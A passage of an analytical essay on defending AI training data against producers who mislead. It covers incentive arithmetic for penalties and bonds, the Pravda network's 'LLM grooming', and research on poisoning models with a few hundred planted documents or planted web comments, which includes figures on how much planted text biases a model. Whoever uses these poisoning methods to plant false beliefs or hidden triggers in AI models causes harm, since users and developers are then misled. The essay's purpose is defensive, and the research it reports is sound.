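7. Make sure that a dishonest certifier has more to lose than a producer would pay it. With the $2,400 penalty from the earlier example, a flagged label costs the site $2,500, so it might pay the certifier nearly that much to ignore a false one. If rechecks expose 16% of such favours (a 20% chance of a recheck times a detection rate of 0.8), the certifier must stand to lose at least $2,500 ÷ 0.16 = $15,625. A small certifier's contract may be worth less than that, in which case it could post a bond. Alternatively, the developer could audit half of all series, which lowers the necessary penalty to $150 and the certifier's necessary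 stake to about $1,560. This is arithmetic and not an experimental result.
8. Once a year, repeat Edelman's test by comparing error rates at certified and uncertified sites, using random checks that the certifier doesn't control. If the certified sites are no better, the developer should stop paying extra for the certificate.

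## Limiting the damage from producers who want to mislead

Audits, bonds and certifiers are meant to stop producers from lying to earn the label premium. An adversarial producer instead gains when a model learns something false. A drug company may want a model to recommend its product, and a government may want a model to repeat its account of a war. Such a producer might give its text away, so a lower premium doesn't discourage it.

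In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced state-coordinated media from training data to the answers of commercial models. They conclude that governments now have more reason to use their control of the media to shape what models write.

### When the lie is worth more than the label

Let *V* be the outside gain, meaning what the producer earns from the model's error. Suppose it keeps *V* even if the checker later exposes the label, because the model has already trained on the text. By falsely marking a series high, it expects to gain

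*g*(1 − *ad*) + *V* − *adF*

Without *V*, the health site's example needed a penalty of at least $2,400. Now the condition is

*F* ≥ ((1 − *ad*)*g* + *V*) / (*ad*)

With *g* = $100, *a* = 0.05, *d* = 0.8 and *V* = $10,000, that is ($96 + $10,000) / 0.04 = $252,400.

| Outside gain from the lie | Smallest penalty that deters it |
|---|---|
| $0 | $2,400 |
| $220 | $7,900 |
| $1,000 | $27,400 |
| $10,000 | $252,400 |

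A careful site accepts a penalty of at most $7,900 because of false alarms. The developer can therefore deter a lie only if its outside gain is $220 or less. Catching more lies helps, but even a developer that caught every one would need a penalty of at least *V*. A site registered last week with $500 in its account can't lose more than that, so it will never pay a $252,400 penalty, whatever its contract says.

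Scoring formulas fail for the same reason. Under the curve that pays up to $10 a claim, a site that states 100% for a claim it knows is false loses $10 on average. That loss would deter a site that only wants the premium, but a drug company could easily afford it.

Since the developer can't raise *F* far enough, it has to lower *V*, the value of a successful lie. In this example it would have to cut *V* by about 98%, from $10,000 to $220. Which defences can do that depends on how the adversary works.

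### Many identities run by one actor

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites look independent but republish material from Russian state media, influencers and officials. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of the sites have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine.

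Exclusion and reputation barely affect an actor that runs 150 sites, because a developer that bans one still faces the other 149. Certification is also weaker against such an actor. If it submits all 150 sites to a certifier that wrongly approves a fifth of bad ones, it will get 30 certificates on average.

Peer prediction can even reward coordinated lying if the sites involved are subtler than the colluders in the test of Google's scheme. Suppose one actor runs four of the five sites that cover a drug, and all four tell the same invented story, which supports half of the claims and contradicts the other half. Any two of these sites always match on the same claim and match half the time on unrelated claims, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 against each other. If the story has no connection with the truth, every comparison with the honest site scores zero. Each fake site then averages 0.375 across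 its four comparisons, while the honest site averages zero.

Requiring a bond on every label works better, since an actor with 150 sites has to post 150 bonds. But each bond still has to be large enough to outweigh *V*.

### An honest record spent on one lie

An adversary can also label its data truthfully for years and lie once, when it matters. At the original rates, the health site earns $27.50 from each honest series after the costs of editing and false alarms. If it sells 199 honest series and one false one, it earns about $5,470 from the honest ones, more than twice the $2,400 penalty, and the developer has paid for the good record that makes the lie believable.

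The chance that an audit exposes the lie is still only 4%. The adversary will pass tests that use a sample of its claims, and it will also pass a certifier's inspection of ten series. A bond that shrinks as a producer builds up a track record will be smallest when the adversary lies. Once a model has learned to rely on a tag, that tag can also make it learn false statements more readily, as the experiments with made-up names showed.

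*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that used a similar cover. After banning the campaign's accounts, the AI company OpenAI found that the operators had set up a "Social Research Center", supposedly to study the Indian diaspora in the region, and recruited local people to do the research. These employees apparently didn't know who they were working for, and much of what the centre published was their own original work. The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

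A certifier who interviewed those employees and read their notes would have found honest researchers. But OpenAI learned much of this from reports that the operators wrote for their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that the operators sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. Nobody has shown that the campaign targeted training data.

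Producers can also fake a good record. The International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts promoted by another group of Russian accounts, claimed links to well-known scholars. OpenAI checked 36 articles published under its experts' profiles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. A developer that scored these articles for accuracy might have rated the institute highly for other people's work. Searching for earlier copies would have been more useful.

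### True statements that mislead

Suppose five trials have tested a drug, and it worked in only one. An article that describes that trial accurately and omits the other four contains no false claim. It gets a perfect score under a proper scoring rule, and no challenger can claim its bond. The statement "an editor checked every dose against the trial" is also true.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested how a model picks up a misleading story. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action over fires of all kinds, and police had charged 24 people over fires they were suspected of lighting deliberately. The researchers trained copies of a model on 100 passages from the misleading posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text. They then asked the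 copies for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, using questions that didn't contain the false claim.

| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

The models often kept repeating the story after they stopped giving the inflated number. In another test, the training text gave the correct figure of 24 but kept the misleading wording, and the models still made the arrest claim. A checker who looked up only the number would have passed that text. The wording was itself inaccurate, so the experiment isn't a pure test of selective truth, but it shows that checking figures isn't enough.

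The developer can respond by asking the site to label statements that the article leaves out. For example, it could ask how likely it is that "most trials of this drug found a benefit". The site then has to either admit that this is unlikely or give a label that a checker can prove wrong. This works only if the developer understands the subject well enough to know what to ask.

### False text in a trusted outlet

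An adversary without a good reputation can publish through outlets that have one. In a separate Iranian campaign, operators used seven fake journalist identities to offer online publications articles on the conflict between the US and Iran. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write to editors.

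Some of these outlets checked more than others. The Middle East Monitor, a UK-based publication, ran at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to NPR. Another fake author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a US political site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before they are published. OpenAI compared the campaigns and found that false stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

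This strategy makes the penalties fall on the wrong party. The outlet loses its bond, premium and certificate even if it sincerely believed its label, while the adversary loses only a name it can replace. The threat of these penalties gives outlets a reason to check their contributors, but a small outlet can't investigate a determined intelligence service.

Blocking known propaganda sites doesn't solve this problem. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders judged whether 2,183 search results in nine languages supported recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the supporting pages, because mainstream sites carried such content too. The best language model did better by reading the text itself. It scored 0.73 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of supporting pages it found with the share of its flags that were right.

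### How few planted documents change a model

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. In a related test with a different hidden behaviour, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

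250 articles may not be enough to make a model believe a false claim about a common drug, because the claim has to compete with thousands of accurate articles, whereas no other text in the data contradicts a meaningless trigger phrase. The closest test of belief is in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, which also reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts. The rate of belief was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500, so repetition beyond 100 documents added little. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents, but they used a larger model and a different measure of belief.

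Planted text also has to reach the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied comments that people post on web pages they don't own. They simulated the process without posting on real sites, and estimated that planted comments could survive crawling and filtering on about 0.13% of pages. For comparison, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the training collection they used.

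They then trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and counted how often the model found the favourable statement more likely. For the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the results were:

| Share of training tokens that was planted | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
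| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

One planted token in 100,000 was enough to bias the pretrained model noticeably. Most of the bias disappeared after instruction tuning, in which the model learns to answer users, and larger models kept less of it than smaller ones. All these models were far smaller than current commercial ones. The results are a reason to take small amounts of hostile text seriously, but they don't measure how much harm such text would do to a finished product.

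### Whether chatbots repeat the Pravda network

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. According to The Decoder, the test used 15 false stories, and one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which suggests that people weren't the network's main audience. Researchers call the tactic of publishing content to influence language models "LLM grooming".

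Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubt that LLM grooming works. They repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claims, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on it. The citations came almost entirely from very specific questions on subjects that reliable outlets hadn't covered, which the researchers call data voids. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers as disinformation even though they had flagged the claim.

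A much larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when the questions were about narratives the Kremlin was promoting, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with those narratives. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined subjects with little mainstream coverage. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. That is far above the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, although most of their questions were also about very specific claims. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the two studies tested different models and the 70%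 includes contested claims as well as false ones.

Gaps in coverage can't explain every citation of a hostile source. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of their Russian answers, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. They cited these sources most often on well-documented topics. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, and openly state-run media and institutions for most of the rest.

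These studies don't separate the effect of training from the effect of web pages a chatbot looks up while answering. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of answers from four chatbots, but said it couldn't tell whether large-scale grooming was happening because access to data was limited. Labelling training data wouldn't address the pages chatbots find by search.

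There is better evidence that ordinary state media affects training. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, describe an experiment by Waight and colleagues in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to China's government. *State media control influences large language models* reports that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more positively when asked in Chinese than in English.

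Li and colleagues found that state media supplied only 0.19% of pages in an English web collection in 2025. But the share of those pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The recent increase came mainly from independent publishers blocking the crawlers that collect training data, while controlled outlets mostly didn't. In Uyghur, state media supplied 17.8% of all pages, more than half of which came from controlled outlets. Adversaries keep offering free text while honest producers withdraw theirs, so a developer that pays honest producers for their text also reduces the share of hostile text in its training data.

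### Making a successful lie worth less

#### Verified identity

A developer can ask who owns a site, who controls its bank account and who is responsible for its content. It can then treat 150 sites with one owner as a single producer, so that a ban applies to all of them. Otherwise, an owner can escape any limit on a single site by opening more.

Developers can also exclude producers they know to be hostile. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. For comments, Graf and colleagues suggest that sites require users to log in and that developers give less weight to pages that allow anonymous posts.

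Verifying who owns a site doesn't show why they publish. The employees of the fake research centre were real people with real names. Verification is also a greater burden for small producers. If an ownership check costs $200, it adds $1 a series for a site with 200 series, but $100 a series for a blogger with two, which is the whole premium. The developer could pay for the check, but it would be harder to compensate a nurse who writes anonymously for fear of losing a job. A third party could confirm the nurse's identity without passing it on, though the nurse would have to trust that party.

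#### A cap on any one source's influence

A cap limits how much one owner's text can affect the model. If the cap doesn't rise with the owner's reputation, it is the most direct protection against an owner who uses a long honest record to get one lie believed.

The developer should limit the number of documents from one owner that support the same claim, say to ten. An owner with 150 sites could then get only ten such articles into training, rather than up to ten from each site, or 1,500 in total. A cap on each owner's share of all training text would be far too loose. The 250 documents that compromised Souly and colleagues' largest model made up 0.00016% of its training data, so a 1% cap would have allowed about 6,000 times as much.

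But a cap is unlikely to reduce *V* by the necessary 98%. In the experiment with 40 false facts, cutting the number of documents from 500 to one reduced belief only from 32% to 8%, and the model might have accepted some of those claims without any training. Under a cap, producers gain nothing from flooding the training data with documents, but a single well-placed article may still do harm.

Most small producers will never reach a limit of ten articles on one claim. Exceptions include a clinic that has written 40 articles about one rare disease and is almost the only source on it, and a small newspaper in a language with few other newspapers. The developer could let such producers exceed the limit after a person has checked the additional articles.

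#### Independent corroboration for consequential claims

Before training on a claim that could change a patient's treatment or a voter's decision, the developer can require support from several sources that obtained their information separately. Suppose an adversary has a 20% chance of getting a false claim into any one trusted outlet. If the developer requires three outlets that check claims independently, the adversary succeeds 0.8% of the time. A lie worth $10,000 to the adversary if it succeeds is then worth $80 on average, so an ordinary penalty can deter it.

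But if all three outlets copy the same news agency, the adversary only has to deceive the agency, and the adversary's chance of success is still 20%. The developer therefore has to count such copies as one source, as it would with articles based on one press release. Even then, corroboration can let through a selective account, because several honest outlets may independently report the same successful trial.

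This rule against uncorroborated claims is hardest on a small site that is the first to report something true. A doctor's blog may be the first to report a side effect, and the rule would keep that warning out of the model. The developer should send such claims to a checker instead of discarding them, and pay the premium in the meantime. It can also apply the rule only where an error would matter. An article about the history of a hospital could be exempt, for example, because few people have anything to gain from falsifying it.

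#### Delay before use

If the developer waits before training, other people have time to expose a lie, and an exposed lie earns the adversary nothing. Let *q* be the chance that someone exposes it in time. The producer now keeps the premium and the outside gain only if the lie survives, so Tunçer's condition for bonds applies, with *g* added to *V*:

*F* ≥ (1 − *q*)(*g* + *V*) / *q*

| Chance of exposure before training | Smallest penalty when *V* = $10,000 |
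|---|---|
| 4% | $242,400 |
| 50% | $10,100 |
| 60% | $6,733 |
| 80% | $2,525 |

Waiting barely helps if only the developer is checking, because it detects just 4% of lies. If waiting brings enough outside scrutiny to expose more than half of them, the penalty falls below the careful site's limit of $7,900, as long as the extra scrutiny doesn't also cause more false alarms. Public news may get that much scrutiny, but a privately licensed archive won't.

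A short delay may not be enough. OpenAI exposed the Iranian campaign in October 2026, 15 months after the campaign's earliest article appeared.

Repairing a model after training is a poor alternative. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capital cities, then used each model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards. When asked directly, the models nearly always preferred the false capital, but their yes-or-no answers led to it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than those of models trained on true capitals. Later training on the truth restored the correct direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them. A developer who tested the repair only with direct questions could wrongly conclude that it had worked.

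Delaying the use of a text costs honest producers money if the developer also delays payment. A blogger who borrows at 20% to cover a $100 premium that arrives a year late pays $20 in interest, out of a profit of $27.50. The developer could avoid this by paying on delivery and delaying only its use of the text. But news loses value with age, so a small site that competes by being quick would still suffer.

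#### A label as a reason for more scrutiny

The developer can use a "high" reliability label to help decide what to check, without giving the text extra weight in training. If a site labels a consequential claim "high" and other sources disagree, the developer sends the claim to the checker before training on it. A false "high" label then draws scrutiny to the claim without increasing its influence on the model. The developer can still give an article less weight when its producer labels it "low", since producers rarely gain by understating the reliability of their own work.

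If the checker can't determine whether a claim is true, the developer should leave it out of the training data. Training on it with a warning is risky, because the model may learn the claim anyway.

Extra checks cause more false alarms, which small producers are the least able to absorb. A careful site makes $40 per series after editing. At the $2,400 penalty, it loses an average of $250 × *a* per series to wrongful flags, where *a* is its audit rate, so it loses money on honest work if extra checks push *a* above 16%. The developer should therefore fine producers only for failing random audits, and leave out any text that fails an extra check.

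Honest producers' labels also become less valuable to the developer. A careful site can no longer get its articles more weight by labeling them reliable, so the developer has less reason to pay a premium. If the premium falls below the cost of editing, even an honest site will stop checking its weak articles.
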